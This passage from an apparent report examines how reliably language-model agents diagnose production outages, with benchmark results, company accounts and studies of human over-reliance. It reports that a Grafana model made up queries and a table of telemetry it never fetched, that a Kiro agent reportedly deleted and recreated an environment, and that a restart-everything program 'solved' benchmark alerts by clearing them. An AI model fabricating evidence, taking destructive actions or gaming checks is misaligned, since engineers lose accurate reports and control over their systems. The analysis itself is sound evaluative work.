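This is a spurious causal explanation with a confounder, like the overheated machine in the shop. Measuring the servers' cache hit rate probably would have exposed the error, but a dependency graph would not have, because every service and connection in Claude's account was real.

Palcuie corrected Claude six or seven times. After he added a note about the problem to its standing instructions, Claude handled that case but, by his account, kept confusing correlation with causation in others. Kim and colleagues' warnings about common pitfalls also failed to stop misreadings on OpenRCA. Palcuie recognised the false explanation because he had seen the outage many times, but he thinks a new team member would believe it immediately.

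Palcuie found Claude far better than people at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, some requests to Claude Opus 4.5 were failing, and Claude traced the errors to the code that handles images. It then found that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images and came from about 200 accounts. Those accounts belonged to a group of about 4,000, created in the same period with the same email pattern, and the other 3,800 had not yet sent a request. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed the errors as an ordinary bug and not alerted the team that handles account abuse.

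In another incident, a colleague of Palcuie's who had been on the team for only two or three months had Claude examine the logs of some crashing servers. Claude found the file and line where the program crashed before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs. He points out that Claude had searched for signals but had not yet explained why the servers crashed.

The difference between these cases fits his general account. Claude did well when the next step was to fetch more data, and badly when it had to interpret a pattern it had already found. Claude also reached a causal conclusion in the fraud case, but through a series of queries that could each have ruled it out, whereas in the cache case it explained the graph it had been given.

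Claude also tends to settle on one cause too early when it drafts a postmortem, the written review of an incident. Palcuie says that real outages have several contributing factors, including decisions from years ago that appear in no document Claude can read. The drafts are readable and convincing, which is why he asks colleagues not to share them before a person has checked them. If unchecked drafts circulate, later investigations may treat their mistakes as facts. (He also worries that engineers will lose their own diagnostic skill.)

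### A better report from the same company

Another team at Anthropic is more enthusiastic in *Claude on call*, which describes an agent that responds first when something goes wrong with the systems that test and release the company's code. In half of incidents, the agent posts its first analysis within about 14 minutes, and at its quickest it has found the root cause within four.

In one case, about 44 tests on a new service had stopped running. Claude found that they stopped when someone turned on a feature flag, a switch that enables new code, that morning. It said turning the flag off would be safe. An engineer did so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the rules for skipping the tests were gone and the error rate was back to normal.

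That confirmation is better evidence than a plausible report, because reversing the suspected change made the symptom go away. Engineers usually can't run such a test during an outage, but here it was easy. A failure in testing software with a recent, reversible change is also much easier to diagnose than a lost cache in a system that serves customers, so the two Anthropic accounts can both be accurate.

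The team admits that Claude isn't always right the first time, but gives no error rate. Its article also promotes the product that runs the agent. In one incident, the engineer made the mistake of drawing an assumption from a configuration file without checking the metrics, and Claude recorded a lesson telling future investigators to query the data before forming a theory.

### Amazon's overnight investigator

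*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes in more detail the limits that Amazon's team for Kiro, a coding assistant, places on its agent. In one incident, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning when responses from one of Kiro's models were stopping partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, reporting that customers were affected and that the cause was either a bug or a problem with scaling capacity. The on-call engineer read the evidence and chose what to do next.

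Somarouthu presents this as a success, and the agent did well to leave two explanations open where many benchmarks would have required it to pick one. But the post also says that the agent had ruled out every competing hypothesis, which is hard to reconcile with a diagnosis that still included two. The post doesn't report which explanation was true.

A case from a week earlier is more informative because it began with the same plausible explanation that had misled Claude at Anthropic. Errors on a new model looked like the result of a general capacity shortage. The agent matched each error to a record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the isolated groups of servers that handle requests. A general shortage should have affected the other groups too. The agent proposed that the groups had unequal quotas, checked this, and found a bug in another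 service that Kiro depends on. As with payment's response times in the shop, the query was useful because its result would differ depending on which explanation was correct.

The agent uses read-only credentials to inspect Amazon cloud accounts. Of all its tool calls, 96.9% only read data, and the team can require approval for the rest. Each claim the agent posts links to the query behind it. For hard judgment calls, it consults models from three companies and gathers more evidence if they disagree. It also drafts new troubleshooting guides, which engineers review before other agents rely on them.

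These limits reduce the damage from false diagnoses but don't prevent them. A read-only agent can still send an engineer to the wrong service. A link to a real query doesn't show that the agent interpreted the result correctly, since Claude based its false account of the cache on a real graph.

The Kiro team has also had trouble with its agent's memory, which stores engineers' corrections as lessons and supplies them to every later session. The software that collects the corrections once accepted whatever text was pending, so it saved bad text as lessons. Palcuie sees the same risk in unchecked postmortems, since an error in shared notes can mislead many investigations instead of one.

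### Success rates and who counts them

HockeyStack, which makes software for sales teams, reports that its in-house debugging agent finds the right root cause 92.4% of the time, with a median of 4 minutes and 12 seconds from alert to diagnosis. AWS reports that early customers of its DevOps Agent cut their repair times by "up to 75%", which describes the best result rather than the average.

HockeyStack's figure is not comparable with the 26% in CloudIR-Bench. Its agent works on bugs in the company's own product, can read the code and can try to reproduce each bug, whereas the CloudIR-Bench models had only a short summary. HockeyStack also counted its own results. If it counted a diagnosis as correct because an engineer accepted it, it would have missed any false explanation that the engineer believed.

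Mendral, which sells a diagnostic agent, reports in *How we know if our agent is right* that customers accepted 68.3% of the agent's proposed code changes, out of 628 they decided on in 60 days. Acceptance is the quality measure for which Mendral has the most data, but the company also calls it its noisiest signal. A customer might accept a useful change that came with a false explanation, or reject a correct change for unrelated reasons.

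Users rarely gave clearer feedback. In the same 60 days, the agent completed 35,305 sessions, and users challenged a diagnosis and supplied missing context only 94 times, about once in 375 sessions. Mendral calculates that 0.88% of its results were demonstrably wrong, but stresses that this is a minimum because customers leave most results unmarked. The true rate could be many times higher.

None of these companies compares its agent with engineers who investigated the same incidents without it. HockeyStack says its engineers used to need more than two hours for the same bugs, but the bugs, code and tools may have changed since. Even a proper comparison of speed would not show whether the agent's explanations were true, because repair times could fall if the agent gathers logs quickly, even when engineers ignore its theory about the cause.

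A small team's experience supports that possibility. In an account published by CNCF (2026), the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, two engineers at the company STCLab describe spending 15 to 20 minutes on the same first checks after every alert before they built an automatic investigator from open-source tools. They concluded that their runbooks, the written instructions for handling each alert, mattered more than the choice of model.

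Grafana Labs' *Knowledge Graph as context for LLMs*, which mainly reports a trial of giving models a map of the system, also describes an accidental run in which a model made up both its queries and their results, including a full table of error rates from data it had never fetched. This was a single run on an older model, so it doesn't show how often agents make up telemetry.

Companies are giving these agents more responsibility. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports that the vendor NeuBird launched a product in December that puts its agent in charge of coordinating incident response. The agent calls in people when it needs their judgment. The article, an interview with NeuBird's president, gives no error rates.

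### Wrong leads in outage reviews

The accounts from Anthropic and Amazon describe mistakes, but none describes an outage that a model's false diagnosis made longer or worse. Such delays could easily go unrecorded, because a review can give the true cause of an outage without mentioning the time engineers spent on a false one. The fields that Tran and colleagues extracted from public reports include the cause, the repair, the effect on customers and a timeline of updates, but not the wrong leads that engineers followed.

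The lost-cache incidents in Palcuie's talk are the clearest case, because the same false explanation came up repeatedly in real incidents of this type. He rejected it because he already knew the actual cause. His talk shows that the error happens in practice, but not how long an engineer who believed the explanation would have spent adding servers.

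## What a false diagnosis does to repairs and to engineers' trust

The harm from a false diagnosis depends on what people do next and how soon someone doubts it. Without a full account of one such outage, we have to infer how the harm unfolds from evidence about the separate steps.

### From a false story to a second disturbance

Suppose the model tells the shop's on-call engineer that payment slowed checkout, and the engineer believes it.

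| Step | In the shop | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong team gets the call | The payment team wakes up and the database team sleeps on | Inferred |
| The real fault continues | Stock-db's disk keeps stalling | Testimony, no timings |
| The repair misses the fault | Someone restarts payment, and pages stay slow | Measured on test systems |
| The repair does its own damage | Customers can't pay during the restart | Inferred |
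| Evidence disappears | The restart wipes whatever payment held in memory | Inferred |
| The false story enters the record | The written review blames payment | Documented in part |
| A later diagnosis repeats it | The agent suspects payment first next time | Inferred, with one related case |

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 90 failures on live test systems. In one of them, a disk intermittently returned errors when programs read from it. Stratus, an agent built for operations work, and the coding agent Claude Code both blamed the application's error handling, and neither proposed examining the disk in any run. A company acting on that diagnosis would send the problem to the application's developers, although the fault was in the disk.

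The evidence that false diagnoses delay repairs is mostly anecdotal. In *Human Factors in the Age of AI Ops*, a talk to reliability engineers, Redick (2026) reports having seen outage minutes wasted on false positives "countless times", but gives no count. *PACE-LM* (2023) described a cloud incident in which GPT-4's suggested cause was so far from the real one that following it would have led engineers away from the repair. The researchers judged this by comparing the two causes, since nobody had acted on the wrong one.

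Clark and colleagues do have measurements for the repair. Each agent first submits a diagnosis and then tries to fix the running system, without learning whether the diagnosis was right. These are the success rates when the systems had no unrelated disturbances:

| Agent and model | Repairs that worked after a right diagnosis | Repairs that worked after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 62% |
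| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 54% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76% | 35% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 68% | 22% |

Agents were much less likely to repair an incident after a wrong diagnosis, but they sometimes still succeeded. In some cases the agent recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy that happened to work. In others it noticed that the failure persisted and formed a new hypothesis. Stratus with Sonnet averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a right one.

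The gap probably overstates the harm done by the diagnosis itself, because a difficult failure can be hard both to diagnose and to repair. On the 13 problems with unfamiliar kinds of failure, for example, Codex did much worse at both. The repair score also depends on the state the agent leaves the system in, so it doesn't measure how much the failed attempts would have disturbed customers.

Between 29 and 40% of the commands that Claude Code and Codex used to change the system came from the family that restarts a service. Many restarts are sensible, but a restart can make a false diagnosis look right. In the shop, restarting payment would kill the receipts job, and payment's processor use would fall back to 30%. An engineer watching that graph might think the repair had worked. If stock-db's disk happened to recover in the same few minutes, everyone would think so. Clark and colleagues note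 that in an older benchmark, ITBench, a program that keeps restarting things can "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems by clearing the alert while the defect remains.

A needless restart can also cause new problems. Some systems are prone to metastable failures, in which a brief disturbance starts an overload that sustains itself. In one SREGym problem, calls between services time out after 50 milliseconds and callers retry up to 30 times. Under heavy traffic, a short burst of processor load is enough to start a retry storm that continues after the burst ends. Restarting a healthy service under such traffic could plausibly do the same, although Clark and colleagues didn't test this.

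Two disputed cases at Amazon come closest to showing real damage. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report that engineers had let the company's Kiro agent make some changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames user error and calls AI's involvement a coincidence. The agent was changing a system, not diagnosing one, so the case is relevant only to what an agent might do once it has permission to act.

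The other case concerns outages of Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Fortune (2026), again citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that this reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that its cause was unrelated to AI, and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. But it acknowledged that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon didn't specify in its statement whether the advice was a diagnosis.

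### How a false story gets into the record

Models increasingly write the records too. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a paper on computer security teams, cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced factual errors. Summaries that people and models wrote together did better.

An agent may then rely on its own record of past incidents when it investigates new ones. Anthropic's agent for testing and release failures automatically adds each resolved incident, with its cause and repair, to a file of lessons, which it reads before every new investigation. When a pattern recurs often enough, the team moves it into the agent's standing instructions.

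Palcuie's worry about unchecked postmortems applies to such a file too, and its errors could compound. If the shop's agent wrongly recorded that the receipts job had slowed checkout, it would suspect payment the next time a slowdown coincided with that job, and might record the same cause again. Three such entries would look like three independent pieces of evidence, even though the first had partly led to the other two. Anthropic reports no case of this, and an engineer who spots the error can correct the file. The danger is greatest when the site has recovered and nobody has a reason to look again.

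### When a fast answer saves time

A tool that is sometimes wrong can still shorten outages on average, depending on how often it is wrong and how much time each wrong answer wastes. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose engineers need 40 minutes to diagnose an incident by hand. A tool answers in 5 minutes. If the answer is wrong, acting on it costs another 30 minutes before the engineers start again by hand. A right answer therefore takes 5 minutes in all, and a wrong one takes 5 + 30 + 40 = 75. If the tool is right with probability p, the average is

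5p + 75(1 − p) = 75 − 70p minutes.

This is below 40 only when p is above 50%. At exactly 50%, the tool is much faster in half of cases and much slower in the other half, so it saves no time on average.

Now add a 5-minute check that catches 80% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. A right answer takes 10 minutes. A wrong answer that the check catches takes 5 + 5 + 40 = 50, and one that it misses takes 80, so wrong answers average 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 56. The overall average becomes

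10p + 56(1 − p) = 56 − 46p minutes,

which is below 40 once p exceeds about 35%. The check saves time only while p is below about 79%. Above that, the tool is right so often that checking every answer costs more than the errors it prevents.

| Tool's accuracy | By hand | Tool alone | Tool and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 min | 54 min | 42 min |
| 50% | 40 min | 40 min | 33 min |
| 70% | 40 min | 26 min | 24 min |
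| 90% | 40 min | 12 min | 15 min |

The accuracy the tool needs depends heavily on how much time a mistaken repair wastes. If it wastes 120 minutes instead of 30, perhaps because someone restarts a large database, the tool alone needs to be right 78% of the time to break even. With the check, it needs to be right only 53% of the time, and the check remains worthwhile until accuracy reaches about 95%. A sensible team would therefore check a proposed database restart more carefully than a suggestion to open another graph.

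At 70% accuracy, the unchecked tool saves an average of 14 minutes per incident, but it lengthens three incidents in ten from 40 minutes to 75. This calculation assumes that every incident takes equally long by hand. If the tool fails mostly on the hard ones, its errors will lengthen the outages that were already the longest. The calculation also leaves out the harm that a false entry in the record does to the next team.

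### Why people accept explanations that are wrong

The check in that calculation is only as reliable as the person or program doing it. The best evidence on how well people do would come from experiments that give on-call engineers wrong explanations from a language model during an incident, but there seem to be none.

*Revelio* (2021) used participants and a task similar to those in production incident diagnosis. Twenty developers diagnosed faults in distributed systems, and a machine-learning tool that suggested debugging queries raised the share who found the right cause in time from 60% to 90%. Among correct diagnoses, the average time fell by 72%, or about 14 minutes. Because the tool left the explaining to the developers, the result mainly supports using machines to gather evidence.

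Among professionals who have discussed the problem at length, the closest to incident engineers are analysts in security operations centres, who investigate alerts about possible attacks under similar time pressure. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. When shown five risks of language models, including hallucination and data leaks, the analysts generally rated over-reliance highest. They blamed it on inexperience, habit, fatigue, time pressure, a weaker sense of personal responsibility, and the coherent explanations models can give for wrong answers. A few admitted that they didn't always verify a model's answers, and one manager said that after a run of good results people "skip the review, because it's easier, right?"

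Interviews record what people believe they do, which may differ from what they actually do, but older human-factors research on how people work with machines supports the interviews' main point. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of work in aviation, medicine and the military. The review found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they are mentally overloaded. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. People follow incorrect advice from the machine, as when the shop's engineer restarts payment, and they overlook what its output omits, which here would be stock-db.

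A recent experiment isolates the effect of the explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were 25 people in each of five groups, which saw different kinds of explanation:

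| What the group saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments both make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures support this only for the one-sided arguments. The full reasoning made people accept more right answers but just as many wrong ones. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgments, so the differences in the last column could all be due to chance. It's safer to conclude that no explanation made people good at spotting errors, since even the best group accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

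People were also poor judges of which explanations had helped them. When they rated the model's full reasoning as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

An engineer can open payment's spans, but these participants couldn't look anything up, so they resemble an engineer who only reads the model's report, finds it convincing and acts. Those who saw a one-sided argument rejected 42% of wrong answers and 26% of right ones. In the repair-time example, a 5-minute check with those rates would raise the break-even accuracy from 50% to about 58%. Judging an explanation by whether it sounds right could therefore be worse than not checking it.

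According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying an answer takes little effort compared with solving the problem alone. This is encouraging for incident diagnosis, where one query may refute an explanation that took an hour to investigate. *Log-Insight* (2026) reports that engineers at first hesitated to act on the diagnostic tool's generated summaries during outages. The tool's reports list the exact log entries behind each hypothesis and how often they occur in failed and successful requests. Engineers said the tool was usable because they could verify this evidence.

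### Losing trust after errors

Engineers can also trust a tool too little and miss its correct answers. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are a common reason people stop using an automated aid. Earlier studies cited by Thurner and colleagues found that security teams made little use of machine learning partly because its alarms were unreliable. One person whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed recalled a language model that kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look suspicious to anyone who doesn't know the schedule. The shop's receipts job could mislead a model in the same way every evening.

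No one has measured how many such errors it takes before an on-call engineer ignores a diagnostic agent, or how long trust takes to recover. Distrust may not reduce use. Most of the security staff Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted people to stay in charge of decisions, but many were eager to adopt the models because they felt competitors and attackers left them no choice. Among software engineers more generally, *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) found that most were wary of using a model's output without review. But about half often consulted a model before documentation or colleagues, and an engineer who does that during an outage sees the model's explanation before forming their own.

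### Should an agent respond first?

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that companies should let agents answer alerts and page a human when needed. In his experience, most alerts need someone to read the telemetry and conclude that nothing serious is wrong, which he says an agent can now do. Teams also set their alarms to ignore weak signals so that engineers aren't woken too often. An agent could investigate thousands of these signals, repair what it can, and call an engineer only for something new, with the evidence ready. Tane is building a company, Polylane, on this idea.

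Tane proposes a two-week trial that any team can run. The team picks the alert that everyone dismisses unread, has an agent post its analysis before an engineer looks, and counts how often engineers reach a conclusion the agent didn't. The trial is useful, but it is biased in the agent's favour. An alert that everyone dismisses is usually a false alarm, so an agent that always answered "nothing is wrong" would do well. Engineers who have already read the agent's answer may also simply agree with it, and the trial would then count their over-reliance as the agent's accuracy. Including some alerts for real outages would fix the first problem, and hiding the agent's analysis until the engineer has written one would fix the second.

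In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) replies directly to Tane. He expects agents to resolve many incidents, but worries about complex ones in which an agent doesn't recognise its limits, tries a repair and makes matters worse. The engineer who takes over then faces a fault that was already too hard for the agent, and must also work out what the agent has done to the system. The engineer may even have to contend with agents that keep repeating their failed repairs. Hochstein compares this to accidents in which pilots struggled with complex flight automation.

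This is a prediction, and Hochstein gives no example of such an outage. In SREGym, repair attempts doubled after a wrong diagnosis, which makes the first half of the prediction believable. But the same result gives Tane some support, because the agent that averaged 3.82 attempts could undo its failed ones and still repaired 62% of the failures it had misdiagnosed. The harm from a wrong diagnosis therefore depends largely on whether the agent's actions are reversible.

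Many engineers would settle for less than Tane proposes. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) surveyed developers about the AI systems they wanted, including 101 who worked in infrastructure and operations. About 41% of those 101 wanted help finding the affected services and the changes that might be responsible at the start of an incident, but they insisted on human approval before AI changed anything in production. An agent limited in this way can't by itself cause the incident Hochstein fears, though it can still lead a tired engineer to approve a bad repair.

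Human approval also does little to keep engineers in practice. *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026) raises this concern, drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's observation in *The Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation removes the routine work operators practise on and leaves them responsible for the abnormal cases. They therefore need more skill and training than before. Kalache predicts that average repair times will fall while the hardest incidents take longer, because the engineers who inherit them will no longer know their systems. InfoQ (2026), reporting on a discussion by the training company Uptime Labs, also expects people to be left with the rare, ambiguous and serious failures.

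Kalache recommends regular practice on simulated outages, like the flight simulator training that airline captains do. His employer, Rootly, has built such simulations with Uptime Labs, so both companies have a commercial interest in the argument. One of his examples also shows the limits of practice. The crew of TransAsia Airways Flight 235 misidentified an engine problem shortly after take-off and crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. Airlines already train pilots for engine failures, so although practice probably improves the odds of a correct diagnosis under pressure, it doesn't guarantee one.

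Google's engineers take nearly the opposite view of manual skills. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that as agents take over basic repairs, it is counterproductive to try to preserve skills that can't keep up with the scale of the work. They think engineers should instead design limits for the agents, prepare the data for testing them and supervise their behaviour.

Neither side offers measurements of how engineers' skills change once agents respond first. Google's position is strongest for routine repairs, since few people need to practise a restart that software performs reliably. It is weaker for diagnosis. If the shop's agent wrongly identifies payment as the cause and a safety limit stops it from restarting anything, it does no further damage, but someone still has to find the stalled disk.

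## Trials of restricting the model to known dependencies and measured facts

Engineers often believe a convincing false diagnosis, so several teams have tried to keep the model from producing one. Some let it move only between components with a known dependency. Others have ordinary code collect the evidence, or make the model choose its answers from a list. These systems usually beat the agents their developers compared them with, but hardly any of the experiments separate the effect of the restriction from the effects of the rest of the system.

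### Agents that follow the calls

GALA, the system by Tian and colleagues, sends agents along a dependency graph built from traces. The current version works like this:

1. Ordinary software ranks the services twice, once from metrics and once from traces, and a language model merges the rankings.
2. Six agents start in parallel at the top six suspects. Each reads its suspect's metrics and error logs, and the timings of calls to and from it.
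3. Each agent rates its confidence that the suspect is the root cause. At 0.6 out of 1 or above, it stops. Below that, it examines the suspect's direct callers and callees, two at a time in random order, until one reaches 0.6 or none remain.
4. A final agent ranks the suspects. Its first choice must explain the symptoms the other agents found, and one agent's persuasive account must not override stronger measurements from step 1.

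In the shop, an agent that started at checkout could examine frontend, payment and inventory, but not stock-db, which is two calls away. To examine stock-db, another agent would have to start there or at inventory.

With GPT-4.1 mini, GALA ranked the right component first for 74% of 90 faults in Online Boutique and 73% of 90 in Train Ticket. Flow-of-Action, the best of the other methods that used a language model, scored 48% on each system. The best conventional program on each system, which used no language model, scored 67%. GALA's lead over those programs is therefore six or seven faults out of 90.

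It is unclear how much of this comes from confining the agents to the graph. Tian and colleagues also tested a ReAct agent, which scored 44% and 24% and often drifted away from plausible suspects. But that agent could also visit neighbouring services, and GALA had other advantages, including the merged rankings and the final comparison. Removing GALA's graph search lowered its accuracy, but also removed the agents that read the evidence. A cleaner test would keep those agents and send them to randomly chosen services instead of neighbours. In a shop with 17 services, six starting points and all their neighbours may cover so much of the system that the restriction seldom excludes anything.

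Tian and colleagues report that mABC, a team of agents that vote on a diagnosis, frequently named services that did not exist. An agent that can visit only the services in a graph has much less opportunity to make this error.

GALA's evaluation did not include a count of invented dependencies in its reports, but three engineers rated how well the reports supported their claims with evidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, GALA averaged 4.2 for Online Boutique and 3.8 for Train Ticket, against 3.1 and 2.8 for Flow-of-Action. Two language models also graded the Online Boutique reports, and Qwen3 gave GALA 1.8 while Llama 4 Maverick gave it 5.0. Qwen3's grading required reports to quote log lines or measurements, while Llama's also accepted paraphrases. GALA's explanations are probably better supported than its rivals', but an engineer would still have to look up many of the measurements behind them.

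### Adding a map of the code

A service graph can lead an agent to the right service without showing it what is wrong there. *PRAXIS* (Cui, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the model a second graph for each service, which shows how blocks of that service's code depend on one another.

When an alert persists, PRAXIS fetches the current service graph and has the model choose up to five components to investigate. At each one, the model reads logs, metrics and recent events, then moves through the code one block at a time. If it selects a block that doesn't exist, the software rejects the selection and makes it choose again. The model then labels the component as the primary failure, a symptom or unrelated. PRAXIS adds everything that component depends on to the queue, along with up to three components the model suggests, and continues until the queue is empty.

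Cui and colleagues tested this on 30 faults in a live application, with five models and five runs per fault. GPT-5 Codex did best. The explanation counted as right only if it identified the faulty code or setting and how that caused the incident:

| Set-up with GPT-5 Codex | Right component | Right explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct agent | 11.4% | 0% |
| ReAct agent with tools for reading code | 8.0% | 0% |
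| PRAXIS without code | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| PRAXIS with code as plain text | 59.2% | 32.7% |
| Full PRAXIS | 73.9% | 61.5% |

The ReAct agent did a little better with another model, but never gave the right explanation in more than about 10% of runs.

The last two rows are a good test of the code graph because both versions had the code. Organising it as a graph nearly doubled the share of correct explanations. The separate effect of the service graph is less clear, since every version of PRAXIS had it. The nearest comparison is between the plain ReAct agent and PRAXIS without code, which scored 30 points higher on identifying the component but only 13 points higher on explaining the cause. Even that gain may have little to do with the service graph, because PRAXIS also makes the model work through the whole queue, whereas the ReAct agents tended to stop as soon as something nearby seemed to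 explain the alert.

The faults also suit a system that reads code, since 25 of the 30 are in code or configuration. The model has to be able to work within the restrictions, too. Mistral Medium 3.1 gave the right explanation in 10% of its runs as a ReAct agent and 4% in PRAXIS, where it chose poor starting points and didn't follow the required output format. PRAXIS was also slower, averaging about 15 minutes per run, compared with less than two for the ReAct agent.

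### When GPT-4 only writes the report

TAMO, which Wang and colleagues designed to prevent invented dependencies, differs from remedies in which the language model moves along a graph. One trained neural network identifies the faulty component, another classifies the fault, and GPT-4 turns their results into a report with suggested repairs.

The first network learns which components influence one another from patterns in their telemetry and keeps the strongest links for each component. It then passes information along these links to estimate where the fault began. Because the links are inferred from statistics, some may be false, as in other graphs built this way.

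TAMO ranked the correct service first for 72% of faults on a test system that imitates a social network, compared with 61% for the next best method. None of the methods it was compared with used a language model, and Wang and colleagues did not test TAMO without the graph to measure the graph's effect.

TAMO's prompt gives GPT-4 the network's answer as the location of the root cause. In the 28% of cases where the network is wrong, GPT-4 would start from the wrong service and have to explain how that service caused the failure. The prompt also lists the services that call the wrong one, so GPT-4 could build a false explanation entirely from real connections.

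### Evidence cards instead of raw telemetry

*EviRCA* restricts what the model reads. Ordinary code searches the telemetry and summarises its findings on "evidence cards", because agents that write their own analysis code can misuse a threshold or misread a column. Each card describes one kind of anomaly in one component, with its start time, the supporting measurements and possible reasons.

The code compares each metric with the same metric over the whole day, using a test suited to how that metric usually behaves. A metric that is normally near zero, for instance, has to rise by a meaningful amount, because even a tiny rise would be large in relative terms. The code also checks traces for slow or failed calls and logs for unusual bursts of messages. If several programs on one machine slow down together, it adds a card for the machine. If nothing is abnormal enough, it passes on the results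 that came closest, labelled as weak leads.

The model then investigates with a few read-only tools. It can request a component's cards, plot a metric against its normal range, list the slowest services or read sample log lines, but it can't run code. Because the cards list anomalies, those for the shop would probably leave out payment's steady 40 ms. The model could find it with one request, but it doesn't have to make that request.

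The cards worked well in one real case from the telecom system in OpenRCA. Two databases had connection spikes, two programs were slow, and two machines had busy processors. The system's overall performance had dropped at 4:19, so the model ruled out the database spikes, which came more than 15 minutes earlier. One of the slow programs had a busy processor from 4:19, but another program on the same machine was healthy. A fault in the machine should have slowed both, so the model correctly identified the slow program as the cause.

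EviRCA gave fully correct answers for 43.9% of all 335 OpenRCA cases with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 40.6% with Qwen3.7-Plus. The benchmark's own agent scored about 13% with either model and used at least 15 times as much text per case. When the models instead answered in one call, using samples of the metrics that engineers had chosen as most informative, they scored about 15%, so giving a model the right metrics isn't enough.

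These comparisons change the analysis code, the tools and the amount of text at once. *EviRCA* includes tests that remove parts of the evidence, but none that gives the same model the cards and also lets it query the raw telemetry. Such a test matters because the newer models in Bi and colleagues' study did better when they could query raw telemetry than when they received a prepared package. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since EviRCA's model can also look things up. But they don't show whether EviRCA does well because it keeps the model away from the raw data or because its code finds better evidence than the older agent did.

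A model given measured facts can also still make false causal claims. The faulty component was missing from the evidence in only 22.5% of EviRCA's failures on single-fault incidents. In 35%, the model blamed a component that the fault had spread to and that showed stronger symptoms, and in another 14% it got the propagation path wrong. So in about half of these failures, the model had accurate summaries but misjudged which component had affected which.

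### A model that can only choose

Su, Pial and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis*, go further and use a model that doesn't write at all. Jev, made by a company called TypeSafe, answers questions only by picking from the options it receives. Ordinary code does everything else:

1. The code reads the system's settings, recent events, logs and resource use, and summarises the signs of trouble in each component.
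2. Jev picks the component where the fault most likely began.
3. The code gathers more detail about that component and numbers each piece of evidence.
4. Jev labels the component as the origin, a victim or unrelated. It also picks a category of cause and the piece of evidence that best shows how the fault works.
5. If the component is the origin, the code assembles a report from these choices. If it is a victim, the code follows its dependencies, and otherwise it tries another candidate.

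In one test, copies of a web server kept running out of memory. The template specified 256 mebibytes, but each new copy had only 16. The cause was a webhook, a program that can rewrite a component's settings when the component starts. The code found the mismatch and identified which of five webhooks applied to this server. Jev picked the server from 27 components, then the key item from 26 pieces of evidence.

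Jev can't invent a webhook or a dependency in this design, but the report can still contain a false causal claim. The evidence showed a wrong memory limit and a webhook that applied to the server, and the pipeline inferred that the webhook had caused the wrong limit. The inference was correct here, but it would have been false if the webhook had changed something other than the memory limit.

Su and colleagues ran the pipeline five times on each of 21 faults from SREGym, the live benchmark by Clark and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra graded the 105 diagnoses on nine questions, and 80 (76%) passed by scoring at least 0.70. The median diagnosis took 14.6 seconds, and Jev's answers to all 105 cost about 15 cents.

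Sixteen faults passed all five times and five failed all five times, so the repeats added almost no information and the result is effectively 16 out of 21. The true success rate on similar faults could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 92%. When an ordinary agent gives a different answer on a second run, engineers get a useful warning, but Jev's pipeline would usually repeat its mistake.

The result doesn't isolate the effect of the closed list either, because, as Su and colleagues acknowledge, the code did substantial diagnostic work before Jev chose anything. To measure what the list contributes, they could give the same summaries to an ordinary language model, once with the options and once with no restriction on its answers, and count the false claims in each set of reports.

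### Trials by companies that sell the graph

Companies that sell dependency maps have run their own trials, and they have an interest in showing that models need these maps. Grafana Labs sells monitoring software that includes a knowledge graph, a map of a system's components and how they relate. In its replay trial, 10 of 16 attempts without the graph identified the wrong event as the cause. That is a high rate of spurious causal explanations, but with so few attempts the true rate could be from about 35% to 85%.

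In Grafana's accidental run, a model with no working query tools made up its measurements and still wrote a confident diagnosis. Enforcing a rule that a model may use only measured facts therefore requires software that confirms the measurements took place, not just an instruction in the prompt.

Causely, which sells software for causal diagnosis, reports that root-cause accuracy rose from 75% to 100% with its product. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of cases. With four cases, the gain would be one extra right answer. Even a perfect score on 20 cases would be compatible with a true error rate of about 14%.

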